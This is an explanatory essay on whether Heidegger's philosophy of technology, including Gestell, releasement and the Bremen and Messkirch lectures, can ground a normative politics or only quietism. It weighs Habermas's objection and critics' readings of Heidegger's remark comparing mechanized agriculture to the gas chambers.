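# Whether Heidegger's philosophy of technology supports normative politics or only quietism

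## What the dispute is about

The dispute is over whether Martin Heidegger's account of technology can support a politics or only quietism, a word for withdrawal from public affairs that critics use in several senses. Heidegger (1889–1976), a German philosopher, argued that modern technology is at bottom a way of seeing the world in which rivers, forests and people all show up as resources. His answer was an attitude he called releasement, and he attached no programme of reform to it. The German social philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) objected that Heidegger's later philosophy gives nobody a reason for or against any political course and teaches its readers to submit to fate.

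Suppose a government minister who is convinced by Heidegger has to decide whether to license a hydroelectric dam. She now believes that the engineers, the investors and probably she herself see the river only as a supply of power. If she refuses the licence, the country will get its electricity elsewhere, perhaps from solar panels and batteries, which turn sunlight into a supply in much the same way. She could approve the dam and think about it differently, or put the matter to a vote among people who see the river as she did before she read Heidegger. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay that grew out of his lectures of 1949 and 1953, Heidegger wrote that we remain "unfree and chained to technology, whether we passionately affirm or deny it". If so, banning dams and building them may both leave that condition unchanged. The minister has learned something about her situation,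 but it is much less clear whether it helps her decide on the licence.

### The two philosophers

Heidegger made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), an analysis of human existence. In 1933 he joined the Nazi Party and became rector of the University of Freiburg, where he taught for most of his career. His best-known writings on technology date from after the Second World War, when he still doubted that democracy suited the modern age. "Our Europe is being ruined from below with 'democracy'," he wrote to a friend in 1974, in a letter quoted in The New York Review of Books. This record is part of the dispute because a philosophy that supports only quietism gives its readers no reason to oppose even the worst political course.

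Habermas grew up under the regime that Heidegger supported. According to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026), he was perhaps best known for the idea of the public sphere, a space for public discussion beyond state control. His *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) starts from what people do when they try to reach an understanding by talking. A speaker who tells others that a statement is true, or that a rule is right, makes what Habermas calls a validity claim, and takes on a duty to defend it with reasons if someone objects. Nicholls, in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that the problem driving all this work was how a fragile social coexistence, which has kept tearing apart, can succeed.

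In July 1953 Habermas, then a twenty-four-year-old journalist, attacked Heidegger in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* for publishing, without comment, lectures from 1935 in which he spoke of the "inner truth and greatness" of National Socialism. The article dealt only with that book and Heidegger's failure to comment on its contents. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity*, Habermas (1987) made a broader objection to the later philosophy as such, which would need an answer even if Heidegger had never been involved with a political party.

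### Being, Gestell and releasement

In Heidegger's later work, Being is what makes things count as real in a given age. For a medieval Christian, a tree was real as something God had created, while for a modern forester the same tree may be real as so many cubic metres of timber. Heidegger thought that every age has some such understanding and that everything people do in that age takes place within it. He called the sequence of these understandings the history of Being. In his view, people receive these understandings rather than make them. Even Plato, who taught that the truly real consists of Ideas, did not cause reality to appear that way but, Heidegger wrote, "only responded to what addressed itself to him".

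Gestell, often translated as "enframing", is Heidegger's name for the essence of modern technology, the way of revealing in which everything shows up as something to order and use. Things become "standing reserve", stock ready for further use. Heidegger saw this in the phrase "human resources". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of a holiday taken to "recharge our batteries", which makes even rest a means to more work. Because Gestell is an understanding that people have received, no parliament can repeal it, which makes the minister's question awkward. But Heidegger insisted that its arrival is "never a fate that compels". How much freedom that phrase leaves depends on the details of his lectures on technology.

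Releasement translates *Gelassenheit*, an everyday German word for calm or composure. Heidegger recommended it in a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch. Someone who has it keeps using technical things but stays free of them, and no longer wants to master everything.

### What counts as normative politics

Normative politics consists of public claims about what ought to be done, addressed to someone and open to reasons for and against. "Parliament should refuse to license the dam, because the farmers would lose their land and there are better sites" is such a claim, and would be even if the farmers turned out to want the dam. "The river has become a supplier of power" is not, because it only describes. A private resolution to leave the phone at home on Sundays doesn't qualify either, because it is addressed only to the person who makes it. A decree that sends objectors to prison is public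 and prescribes what to do, but it is not open to reasons against it.

The definition is broad. A demand can meet it without a party, a draft law or a theory of the state, and the demand can be to leave something alone as well as to build. The definition also covers bad politics. A cruel proposal can meet it, as long as the people who make it address it to someone and accept that there could be good enough reasons to reject it.

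### Four charges under one name

Critics who call Heidegger a quietist may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest charge against Heidegger is that he urges inaction. His phrase "letting be" encourages this reading because in ordinary German, as in English, it suggests leaving a thing alone. Davis answers in *Gelassenheit* that Heidegger meant nearly the opposite, getting involved with things in a way that actively lets them be themselves. On this reading, "engaged releasement" is hardly a contradiction in terms.

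A philosopher can also fail to give practical guidance. A lecture on the equal dignity of all persons may be true and moving and still not help a voter decide what to think about a tax bill. A reviewer of the essay collection *Heidegger on Technology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a similar worry about Heidegger. The reviewer finds tensions between his big picture and the more specific points that the contributors stress, and takes them to suggest serious limits to the ethical, political and practical use of his thinking.

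Supplying no standards for political judgment is a deeper fault than saying nothing about particular policies. Someone who tells young people to commit themselves fully to any cause gives them no way to tell a good cause from a bad one. The extreme case is decisionism, the view that a decision is justified by being resolutely made, whatever its content. Heidegger came close to inviting this charge in his "Letter on Humanism", a reply to the French philosopher Jean Beaufret, who had written to him in 1946 about the relation between ontology, the study of Being, and ethics. In the text printed in *Pathmarks*, Heidegger says that finding an abode in the truth of Being is "more essential than instituting rules", and that any law not derived from Being is merely something human reason has fabricated. *The Tragedy of the Political*, an Emory University dissertation on Heidegger and the German Conservative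 Revolution, concludes that his thought as a whole cannot provide a normative critique of political violence.

The remaining charge is that Heidegger encourages submission, like an official who tells villagers that history has already decided on a dam and they should accept it. Heidegger would have rejected this. In the *Memorial Address*, a speech he gave in Messkirch in 1955, he contrasted calculative thinking, which plans and computes, with meditative thinking, which asks what the planning means. He said people are at the mercy of technology if they no longer intend to set meditative thinking against merely calculative thinking. So he did call for resistance of a sort, though it is unclear what a village could stop by thinking this way.

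A thinker can be open to one of these charges but not the others, so a defence against one does not necessarily answer the rest. A union leader who calls a strike urges people to stop working, but does so with exact instructions, a standard of fair pay and no submission. A party that tells its members to carry out the laws of history may keep them busy all day and teach them only obedience. A theorist of justice may hold a precise standard and have no advice for the minister. If Davis is right about engagement, Heidegger did not preach inaction, but people can engage energetically in a terrible cause, as Heidegger himself did in 1933.

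Habermas's objection combines three of the charges and relies very little on inaction. He writes that Heidegger's "essential thinking" renounces every empirical and normative question that people could address by argument, which leaves the reader without guidance or standards. Talk about Being, he argues, has no content that anyone could affirm or deny, yet it demands "resignation to fate" and produces "a diffuse readiness to obey" an authority that is never defined. Habermas sees a similar emptiness in the earlier *Being and Time*, which suggested resolve without specifying what to resolve upon.

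### Three questions

Whether the objection holds may vary from case to case. Heidegger's own texts are one matter, the anarchists and ecologists who have borrowed from him are another, and people who now counsel restraint or waiting over advanced AI may owe him nothing. The same three questions can go to all of them:

- What does the position ask, and of whom?
- What reasons could count against it?
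- Who has a say in it?

A campaigner might ask a city council to stop using software to score welfare applicants. Evidence that caseworkers make harsher and less consistent decisions on their own would count against her, and applicants, staff and voters can all speak before the council decides. Even if she has no idea what should replace the software, she has made clear what she is asking for, what reasons bear on it and who has a say. A ministry might have a thousand-page plan for the same service, but consult nobody outside the building and treat each objection as proof that the objector has not understood. Its officials have set out what they want in detail, but they have nothing to offer on reasons or on who has a say.

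The questions are fair to Heidegger because they do not require a political programme, which he never set out to write. A modest request is enough, as long as it is clear whom he is asking. The questions are also fair to Habermas because they require any thinker who wants to change how people live, however deep, to let them see where they could disagree.

These questions also help keep the four charges separate. Asking what a position requires, and of whom, shows whether it urges inaction and whether it guides anyone. A position that has standards will allow some reason to count against it, because a proposal can fail to meet a standard. Asking who has a say shows whether the position calls for submission, most clearly when the answer is that nobody does because history or Being has already settled the matter.

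Heidegger's defenders can object that all this argument is conducted on Habermas's terms. Asking for reasons for and against assumes that exchanging reasons is the right way to judge a philosophy, and Heidegger questioned that assumption. In a 1955 lecture he asked who had decided what reason is, and by what right it had set itself up over philosophy. In *The Principle of Reason* he attacked Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, which he understood as a demand to render reasons. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Geuss, Habermas, and the Rose of Unreason* describes how he used lines by the religious poet Angelus Silesius against the principle. It also reports that he was motivated partly by annoyance with people who pressed him to explain his Nazi engagement. Habermas quotes his remark that "all refutation in the field of essential thinking is foolish".

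A discreditable motive does not make an argument wrong, so this report examines the protest below, together with Habermas's reasoning. But if the thinking of Being stands outside the exchange of reasons, a minister who follows it has no reason to give the villagers who ask her why. Heidegger's defenders need some way for his thinking to change which reasons people can see while remaining answerable to some of them.

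## The lectures on technology, 1949 to 1953

Heidegger first presented his idea of Gestell on 1 December 1949, when he gave four lectures to a club in Bremen under the title "Insight into That Which Is". The audience included businessmen. According to Babich, in *Constellating Technology*, Heidegger did not return to university teaching until 1951. He later expanded the second lecture, "Das Ge-Stell", into "The Question Concerning Technology" and delivered it on 18 November 1953 in Munich, in a series on the arts in the technological age. In the preface to Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* (1977), the translator William Lovitt dates the Munich lecture to 1955. This must be a slip, because he also dates its publication to 1954.

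### From tools to revealing

Heidegger starts with the common definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. He calls this definition "uncannily correct", since even a radar station, though less simple than a weather vane, was also made by people for a purpose. But he argues that a correct description can still miss what matters about a thing. For example, a wedding can be correctly described as an occasion on which two people sign a register, but someone who knew only that would not know what a wedding is.

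The definition matters because it shapes what people think they should do. If technology is a tool, the only problem is how to handle it properly, and people will try to get it "spiritually in hand", trying harder the more it seems to slip from their control. Heidegger asks what would become of this will to mastery if technology were more than a means. He thinks people are worst off when they regard technology as neutral, because then they don't look any further.

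Heidegger turns to causes to find out what a means is, since a means brings about an effect. Philosophers since Aristotle have listed four causes. For a silver chalice, the material cause is the silver, the formal cause is the shape, the final cause is the religious rite the chalice will serve, and the efficient cause is the silversmith. Modern people count little besides the efficient cause as a cause, because they think of causing as producing a result. Heidegger says the Greek word *aition* instead meant something to which a thing is indebted. The chalice is indebted to the silver for its substance, to the shape for being a chalice rather than a brooch, and to the rite for being a sacred vessel. The silversmith considers these three together and so lets the chalice appear.

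Heidegger even claims that Aristotle had no notion of an efficient cause. This is doubtful, because in the *Physics* Aristotle counts the source of a change among the causes and gives the example of a father as the cause of his child. But the rest of Heidegger's argument requires only that making something is also a way of bringing it into view.

He calls this bringing-forth, or *poiesis*. A flower does it by itself when it opens, while a chalice needs a craftsman. In both cases something hidden comes to light, and Heidegger calls this "revealing", his rendering of *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth. *Techne*, from which we get "technology", was part of *poiesis* too. Until Plato's time the Greeks used it alongside *episteme* as a word for knowledge. A shipbuilder has to see the finished ship before he cuts the first plank, and for Heidegger this seeing is more important to *techne* than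 the cutting. Technology is therefore a way of revealing, in which things show up as something.

### The windmill and the power plant

Heidegger himself raises the objection that this account of technology as revealing may suit a silversmith's work but hardly a turbine. He replies that modern technology also reveals things, but by "challenging" nature, which means demanding that it supply energy people can extract and store. An old windmill makes no such demand, he says, because its sails depend entirely on the wind. A mining company, by contrast, stockpiles coal so that somebody can burn it for heat, the heat makes steam, and the steam keeps a factory running, with each stage there for the sake of the next.

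Heidegger's best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. A hydroelectric plant reverses this relation, and the river becomes part of the plant, "a water power supplier". Heidegger expects someone to protest that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He answers, "Perhaps. But how?" He says it is there for inspection by a tour group that the holiday industry has ordered. He contrasts this Rhine with the one in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin.

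Heidegger's contrast between old and new technology is less sharp than he suggests. Medieval millers also stored energy for use on demand, by damming streams and keeping the water in ponds until they needed to run the wheel. Heidegger could reply that a millpond serves one mill, while a power station belongs to a network whose operators keep unlocking, transforming, storing, distributing and switching energy. This difference is real but one of degree, and he doesn't say how extensive a network must be for a technology to count as modern. Andrew Feenberg later complained that the concept of Gestell provides no way to distinguish one technology from another.

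Things revealed in this way become standing reserve. An airliner on a runway is in one sense an object, but it is there to guarantee transport, and every part of it has to be ready for take-off. The German word for object, *Gegenstand*, means something that stands opposite us, and Heidegger thinks things in the standing reserve no longer do.

People can get caught up in the chain without noticing. Heidegger's example is a forester who measures felled timber and walks the same path as his grandfather did. The timber industry now uses the wood for cellulose to make paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which get the public to swallow what they print, so that opinions become available on demand. The forester belongs to this chain, Heidegger writes, "whether he knows it or not". In his view, human beings still never become mere standing reserve, because they do the ordering.

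In everyday German, *Gestell* means a rack or frame, and can also mean a skeleton. Heidegger wanted his audience to hear its two parts separately. *Stellen* means to set or place, and appears in the German verbs for ordering, producing and imagining. The prefix *Ge-* marks a gathering of things, as when *Berge* (mountains) become a *Gebirge* (mountain range). People do the ordering, but according to a later seminar recorded in *Four Seminars*, Gestell itself is "in no way the product of human machination".

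A historian might reply that people did produce it, by inventing modern physics and then applying it. Heidegger answers that the way of seeing came before the machines. Physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery only in the second half of the eighteenth, but physicists had already treated nature as a set of forces that one can calculate in advance, and they designed their experiments to yield results in those terms. He therefore calls physics the "herald" of this way of seeing. If he is right, the problem is older than any factory or investor, and a government won't remove its cause by regulating them. But the same dates fit the ordinary account just as well, in which scientists discovered laws and engineers later found uses for them.

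### Destining and compulsion

Heidegger tried to block the fatalism that seems to follow if nobody decided on Gestell and nobody can repeal it. He uses the related German words *schicken* (to send), *Geschick* (ordinarily fate or skill, but "destining" in Lovitt's translation) and *Geschichte* (history). A destining sends people on their way within an understanding of Being, and he distinguishes it from fate in the sense of "the inevitableness of an unalterable course". People become free when they belong to a destining as listeners and not as people who merely have to obey. The German words for listener (*Hörender*) and bondsman (*Höriger*) are similar.

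The next paragraph of the lecture is the best evidence against a fatalist reading. Heidegger says that once we understand Gestell as a destining, we find ourselves "taken into a freeing claim". We are not confined to "a stultified compulsion to push on blindly with technology", or to rebelling helplessly against it and cursing it as the work of the devil. He says these two responses come to the same thing.

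The minister who has to decide on the dam keeps all her ordinary choices. Heidegger grants that people can "conceive, fashion, and carry through this or that", so she can refuse the licence. She also now knows that a supply of power is only one of the things a river can be, and this gives her a real freedom. In the same way, a man who realises that he has been judging his friends by their usefulness can begin to treat them differently the same day.

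A person cannot bring about a different understanding of Being. "Human activity can never directly counter this danger," Heidegger writes, and human achievement "alone" can never banish it. Given the qualifiers "directly" and "alone", his claim may be no more fatalistic than what most people would accept about a language. No speaker chose the grammar of German, and the grammar does not force anyone to say any particular thing. It changes only through its speakers, though seldom because one of them decided that it should.

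"The Turning", the last of the Bremen lectures, supports this mild reading. Heidegger asks whether man is "helplessly delivered over to technology" and answers that "the direct opposite" is true. He says that Gestell is not a blind destiny and cannot give way to something else without human cooperation.

Other passages in the same lecture are much harder to reconcile with it. Heidegger says people will never master technology, because its essence is Being itself and mastering it would make man the master of Being. He says the turning will come suddenly, at a time nobody knows, and that knowing the time would be ruinous because man's essence is "to be the one who waits". He compares the change to getting over grief, which nobody can do by decision or for someone else. He also holds that Being never runs its course "within a cause-effect coherence". The comparison with a language fails here,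 because linguists can trace how speakers' habits changed a grammar. Heidegger says the turning needs people, but he gives them no way to find out whether anything they did contributed to it.

Heidegger thought that the future was open and that human beings had a part in it, so he was not a fatalist in the usual sense. But the freedom he offers is mainly a freedom to notice things, with the hope that noticing will turn out to be part of the change. He stops there because he thinks any plan to control technology would be one more exercise in control. That is a fair objection to a ministry set up to master technology. It is much weaker against villagers who refuse to give up their river because their grandparents fished in it. They aren't trying to control anything, and Heidegger gives no argument that their refusal must belong to Gestell. A minister who sides with them goes beyond what he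 wrote but doesn't obviously contradict it.

### Danger, the saving power and art

Heidegger thinks the real threat from technology "has already affected man in his essence" and does not come primarily from lethal machinery. People who see everything as stock come close to seeing themselves as stock. At the same time, they behave as "lord of the earth" and get the impression that they meet only themselves wherever they look. Heidegger thought the physicist Werner Heisenberg had described this impression well. Even God can be reduced to a first cause, the maker at the head of a chain of effects. Worst of all, ordering drives out other ways of revealing and then no longer appears as one way among several. A country with perfectly safe reactors and no weapons would therefore still be in danger.

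Heidegger then quotes two lines by Hölderlin: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." His explanation of why it grows there depends on the word "essence". He uses "the essence of technology" to mean the way it holds sway and endures, as one might speak of the essence of a state. He doesn't mean a general kind, as "tree" is the kind to which oaks and beeches belong, so a turbine is not an example of Gestell. He connects enduring (*währen*) with granting (*gewähren*), using an unusual word from Goethe. Since Gestell endures, he reasons, it too is something granted, and it grants people a share in revealing. Anyone who sees this also sees a human dignity that Gestell had hidden, that of keeping watch over how things come to light.

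The step from enduring to granting rests on little more than a play on two German verbs, which does not prove much. But a plainer thought here does not need the verbs. People often notice an assumption only when someone carries it too far. Heidegger mentions talk about "the supply of patients for a clinic", and a reader who winces at the phrase has noticed that patients can be something other than a supply. The more thoroughly people order the world, the more such phrases they will come across.

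"Through this we are not yet saved," Heidegger admits. He says we should foster the saving power "here and now and in little things" and keep the extreme danger in view, but he gives no example of a little thing. The one larger possibility he discusses is art, which suited the lecture series he was speaking in. The Greeks used the word *techne* for the fine arts as well as for crafts, and he thinks their art made the gods present to them. He therefore sees art as related to technology, because both are ways of revealing, but different enough that people can confront technology through art. To make this possible, art would have to be more than something to enjoy or a branch of the culture business. He says "no one can tell" whether it can still do this.

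### The sentence about the gas chambers

In the Munich lecture, Heidegger uses farming as an example. He says peasants used to entrust their seed to the forces of growth, whereas agriculture has become "the mechanized food industry". In Bremen four years earlier, he had also called this industry "in essence the same as the production of corpses in the gas chambers", and the same as the blockading and starving of countries and the production of hydrogen bombs (*Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, translated by Andrew Mitchell, 2012).

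The 1953 version omits the comparison and changes a phrase next to it. In Bremen the chain from ore to uranium to atomic energy ended in "orderable destruction", but in Munich people could release the energy "either for destruction or for peaceful use". Bruce Heinly, a reader from Tennessee, and the historian Peter Gordon exchanged letters in The New York Review of Books about whether Heidegger meant to hide the sentence. Heinly points out that Heidegger said it in a public speech and that the collected edition prints it intact. Gordon replies that this volume came out only in 1994, long after Heidegger's death, and that nobody has yet established why the version published earlier lacks the passage. Scholars knew of the sentence somewhat earlier. Julian, writing in Partisan Review in 1988, mentions a German publication of 1984 and credits the philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe with drawing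 attention to the sentence in France.

Heidegger could be defended on the grounds that he was describing a way of seeing that the farm and the camp have in common, and that he deplored it. In the next lecture in his *Bremen and Freiburg Lectures*, he says that where Gestell dominates, "Everything counts as equal." On this reading he was reporting the levelling, not sharing in it. He also doesn't use "the same" to mean "alike". In that lecture he calls Gestell and "world", his word for a setting in which things can be themselves, "the same", although he thinks them utterly opposed. Babich, who reads the lectures with sympathy but calls the agricultural example "awful", recalls another passage. In it Heidegger asks whether the people killed in the camps had died at all or had merely perished, because their killers had robbed them even of a death of their own, a question no one would ask about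 a wheat harvest.

Vadén (2014), in *Industrial agriculture and concentration camps or the will and evil*, grants that the sentence is a good summary of Heidegger's view that modern people encounter everything as a resource, but thinks it makes the genocide of the Jews all but disappear within the West's forgetting of Being. Gordon objects that Heidegger speaks of the production of corpses and does not use the word "murder", as if a machine had been running by itself and nobody were responsible. He also objects that the comparison puts technologies of sustenance on a level with technologies of murder, when industrial farming keeps alive millions of people who would otherwise have starved.

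Other parts of the same lecture make Heidegger's omission of the murderers seem less like an accident of style. In *Positionality* ("Das Ge-Stell"), he calls it "a mere illusion" that ordering things into stock is in essence only a human machination. He was speaking of coal and rivers, and he did not say that nobody is to blame for a crime, but he never explains how blame fits with this view. In *Thinking Against Humanism*, Wearing (2024) finds the same difficulty in the "Letter on Humanism" and a related dialogue. He argues that Heidegger shifts responsibility for evil from human beings to the history of Being, and he calls the result "a disturbing quietism about evil".

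The defence clears Heidegger of the crudest accusation, that he thought a tractor as bad as a gas chamber, but not of the more serious one, that nothing in his account explains what made the killing a crime. A historian may observe that the same railway carried holidaymakers and deportees, as long as she can also say what made the deportations a crime. Heidegger's account fits the method of the killing, with its transports and installations, much better than it fits the killers' reasons for choosing those victims. Habermas later made this levelling of moral differences part of his objection.

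### The three questions put to the lecture

In Munich Heidegger asked everyone who lives under Gestell, and his listeners in particular, to question technology, remember the danger, and give up the idea that technology is neutral. In "The Turning" he says that before we ask "What shall we do?" we should ponder "How must we think?" He describes thinking as "genuine activity", so he is not demanding inaction. But he never gets to the question of what to do, which leaves a minister who has to decide policy without an answer.

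His lecture also makes value judgments. Plunkett (2024) reads it as a condemnation of the world that Heidegger associates with modern technology, and words such as "monstrousness" and "danger" support this reading. One could even draw a standard from the lecture, that a practice is bad if it leaves no room for things to appear as anything but stock. The minister would then have a reason to prefer a dam that spares the river's fishing grounds and festivals to one that doesn't. But she couldn't use this standard to weigh the festivals against a hospital's need for electricity, and it would condemn the farm and the camp in the Bremen sentence for the same reason.

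A scholar of Greek can dispute what Heidegger says about Aristotle, and a historian of technology can point out that millponds stored energy long before modern power plants. It is far less clear what could count against the claim that Gestell governs the whole age. If someone says that she simply loves the Rhine, Heidegger can reply that the river she loves is on call for the holiday industry. According to Babich, he told his Bremen audience that a radio listener remains a piece of the standing reserve even if he believes he is free to switch the set off. In "The Turning" he dismisses all attempts to assess the present in terms of decline, fate or catastrophe as "merely technological behavior". Presumably he would also dismiss a sociologist's finding that people had begun to treat rivers differently. Heidegger did not need to test his philosophy with surveys, but he makes a claim about how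 everyone in an age encounters everything, and he leaves those people very little they could say against it.

Heidegger does not hand the decision to a leader or a party in these lectures, which is somewhat to his credit given his past. Anyone may join in the questioning, but this gives nobody a say in the destining itself. He ended the Munich lecture by calling questioning "the piety of thought". In a later essay, which Lovitt quotes in his introduction, he explained that he had meant piety in the ancient sense of being obedient or submissive, here to what thinking has to think about. He added that the true stance of thinking was to listen, not to put questions.

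## The 1955 address on releasement and the atomic age

Two years after the Munich lecture, Heidegger spoke about technology to the people of his home town. On 30 October 1955 Messkirch celebrated the 175th birthday of Conradin Kreutzer, a local composer of operas and choral songs, and the mayor had invited Heidegger to give the speech. According to *Martin Heideggers Festrede Gelassenheit* (Denker, 2020), he accepted on condition that he could choose his subject. He said very little about Kreutzer, telling the audience that a talk about the composer's life would only entertain them, whereas a commemoration (*Gedenkfeier*) required them to think (*denken*).

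In 1959 Heidegger published the speech together with a much harder dialogue from the last winter of the Second World War. These two texts, which appeared in English as *Discourse on Thinking* (1966), contain his main account of releasement. In the speech he also quotes eighteen Nobel laureates who had appealed to governments in the summer of 1955 to renounce force. Heidegger shared their worry about the atomic age but did not tell governments what to do about it.

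### Two kinds of thinking

Heidegger told his audience that people today are "in flight from thinking". He granted that nobody had ever planned and researched so much, but he classed all that work as calculative thinking. Someone who thinks this way takes the circumstances as given, has a purpose in view and counts on a definite result. It doesn't have to involve numbers. Parents who choose a school by the careers of its former pupils are calculating in his sense. They would be thinking meditatively if they asked how they had come to see a school as a route to a salary.

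Heidegger says that people need both calculative and meditative thinking, but he complains that they are starting to treat calculation as the only kind. Meditative thinking takes practice, like a craft, but anyone can do it within their own limits by dwelling on what is close at hand.

He also raises two objections on his listeners' behalf. To the objection that such thinking is too lofty for ordinary people, he replies that human beings are by nature the ones who meditate. He never answers the other objection, that such thinking is "worthless for dealing with current business". Denker, who works at the Heidegger archive in Messkirch, writes that reflection is useful to people today precisely because it has no use. Denker has a point, since someone who reflected only when it was useful would still be calculating. But in replying this way, Denker also accepts the charge that Heidegger offers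 no practical guidance.

### The loss of rootedness

Heidegger said the most immediate thought in Messkirch was that a work of art had grown from the local soil. He quoted the poet Johann Peter Hebel, who compared people to plants that must be rooted in the earth to bloom, and asked whether this was still possible. Many Germans had lost their homes at the end of the war, and others had left for the industrial cities. He said those who had stayed were often "still more homeless", because radio, television and magazines were now closer to them than the fields around their farms. He blamed this loss of rootedness (*Bodenständigkeit*, literally a steady footing on one's own soil) partly on bad luck and superficial living, but mainly on the spirit of the age.

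Kreutzer is an awkward example of rootedness, because he spent much of his career in Vienna and died in Riga. If Heidegger replied that the composer kept his roots when he moved, then a farmer's son who moves to a factory town might keep his too, and the spirit of the age would have done less damage to rootedness than Heidegger thought.

Denker finds it remarkable that Heidegger spoke only of displaced Germans and mentioned neither the displaced Russians, Poles and French nor Auschwitz. The omission makes it easier to treat homelessness as a condition of the age that affects everybody. A listener who asked why the Germans of Silesia had lost their homes would soon have come to the war that Germany started. In the speech, as in the Bremen sentence about the gas chambers, Heidegger describes people's suffering without attributing it to anyone.

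Heidegger asked whether people might receive a new ground to stand on "even in the atomic age", while still using its machines. He did not propose going back to an earlier way of life.

### Saying yes and no

Heidegger begins his answer with everyday devices, which everyone depends on more or less. He thinks attacking technology blindly would be foolish, but warns that people can easily become slaves to their devices without noticing. He recommends saying yes to the unavoidable use of devices and no to being dominated by them. People who do this let devices into their daily lives and also leave them outside, as things that are "nothing absolute". He calls this attitude releasement toward things, and expects it to make our relation to technology "wonderfully simple and relaxed".

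A doctor might use a scheduling program that allows ten minutes for each patient. She keeps using it because the clinic would be chaotic without it, but when a frightened man needs half an hour, she gives it to him because she never saw her patients as ten-minute slots. Releasement is more than a mood here because it changes what she does, but it doesn't give her a way to decide whether the clinic should hire another doctor.

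Most of the political difficulty lies in deciding what is "unavoidable". Engineers will tell the minister with the dam licence that the dam is unavoidable, farmers will tell her it isn't, and Heidegger gives her no way to decide between them. He also says that we can let go of our devices "any time", although he has just called them indispensable, and a patient on dialysis cannot let go of the machine. The freedom he means must therefore be mostly inward, and he does say that devices need not affect "our inner and real core". But someone could keep this freedom while using almost any device. A bomber crew could fly their mission calmly and regard the bomb as nothing absolute. Heidegger surely didn't have them in mind, but he says too little about proper use to rule them out.

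Together with releasement, Heidegger recommends "openness to the mystery". He thinks technology has a meaning that people did not invent and do not yet know, and that this meaning stays hidden even as it affects everything they do. In Messkirch he again used the example of farming, but said only that it had become a "motorized food industry" and that the meaning of the change was still obscure. To be open to the mystery is to keep asking about that meaning without expecting to solve it like a detective. *The Inversion of Mysticism* (2018) recommends translating *Geheimnis* as "secret", because "mystery" suggests too quickly that Heidegger was a mystic.

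Heidegger insists that neither attitude comes about by accident. They "flourish only through persistent, courageous thinking", and he tells his listeners that they must find the way into the atomic age, through it and out of it. It is therefore unlikely that he wanted them to be passive.

### Wanting not to will

The dialogue "Conversation on a Country Path about Thinking" addresses the problem of how anyone could acquire releasement by trying. A scientist, a scholar and a teacher discuss the nature of thinking as they walk at night. The scholar says that philosophers have usually understood thinking as representing, or placing things before the mind as objects, and he calls this a kind of willing. For example, a timber merchant who enters a forest has already settled that he will see the trees as timber. If there is a kind of thinking that doesn't represent things in this way, it must be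 free of the will, so the teacher says, "I want non-willing."

The sentence seems self-defeating. The scholar points out that "non-willing" can mean either willingly giving up one's will or something entirely outside the will. The teacher hopes that by giving up their will, they will come closer to what lies outside it. Similarly, people sometimes remember a name only after they stop trying, though they can't make it come to them by deciding to stop. The scientist later concedes that releasement needs "a trace of willing" to begin, but says that this trace then disappears.

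The philosopher Bret Davis translated the longer set of dialogues to which this one belongs. In *Gelassenheit and Will*, he warns against confusing the non-willing Heidegger is after with two other states. One is refusing to will, as a hunger striker refuses food, which takes a great deal of will. The other is being too weak to want anything. Davis counts both as variations of willing, and he admits that the passage from willing to real non-willing remains enigmatic.

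### What Heidegger took from Eckhart

Davis traces the word *Gelassenheit* to Meister Eckhart, a German theologian and preacher who lived around 1300. In the Christian tradition it meant letting go of self-will and leaving oneself to God's will. The teacher in the dialogue says that much can be learned from Eckhart, but the scholar objects that a person who replaces his own will with God's still thinks in terms of will. This objection matters for the charge of submission because it shows that Heidegger saw the danger of exchanging one master for another and meant to avoid it.

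Heidegger may have been unfair to Eckhart. According to *The Inversion of Mysticism*, Eckhart ultimately asked people to abandon even God, and he saw detachment as a preparation for action and as the basis of humility, mercy and love. He also said that if God turned away from the truth, one would have to "cling to truth and let God go". This makes truth a standard by which a person could refuse even the highest authority. The philosopher Reiner Schürmann later drew anarchist conclusions from Eckhart's idea of living "without why".

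Heidegger's dialogue offers no such standard. He uses "truth" to mean the openness in which anything can appear, and releasement consists in belonging to it. Eckhart was ready to hold on to truth against God, but nobody could hold on to truth against this openness, because the two are the same. Heidegger keeps the virtues of patience, gratitude and a noble mind, which would help a person wait well but would not help a judge decide when to be merciful.

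### Waiting and awaiting

When the scientist asks what in the world he is to do, the teacher answers, "We are to do nothing; but wait." This is the most quietist line in either text, and the speakers spend several pages explaining it. They distinguish waiting (*warten*) from awaiting (*erwarten*). A traveller awaiting the 10.15 to Stuttgart knows what to expect and can tell when it is late. In waiting, by contrast, "we leave open what we are waiting for". Good conversation requires a similar openness, since a person who already knows what the other will say stops listening.

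Heidegger relates waiting to the claim that we always see things within some horizon, as a tree or a pitcher. The teacher suggests that this horizon is only the side facing us of a surrounding openness that we did not make, although we tend to think that our own looking creates the horizon. Heidegger calls this openness *Gegnet*, an old dialect word for region that his translators render as "that-which-regions". Waiting can have no object because picturing the openness would turn it into one more object in front of us.

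Waiting without an object is plausible as an account of thinking, because new ideas often come to people who have not decided in advance what those ideas must look like. It works much less well as advice about public affairs. Villagers who await a court ruling on the dam can say after a year that the court has failed them, and they can appeal or protest. If they wait without an object, they have no way to tell when they have waited too long. In Messkirch, Heidegger said that meditative thinking must be able to wait as a farmer waits to see whether the seed will come up. But the farmer knows what he has sown, so he can tell by June whether it has failed and sow something else.

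### Whether releasement is passive

Heidegger's critics have often taken all this for passivity. *Towards the Rehabilitation of the Will in Contemporary Philosophy* (Blok, 2013) collects their charges. Karl Löwith, a former student of Heidegger's, saw only a reversal from wilfulness to sacrificing one's will. The philosopher Herman Philipse called Heidegger's critique of technology a pseudo-religious quietism. He also thinks it leads people to condemn every useful criticism of technology as superficial.

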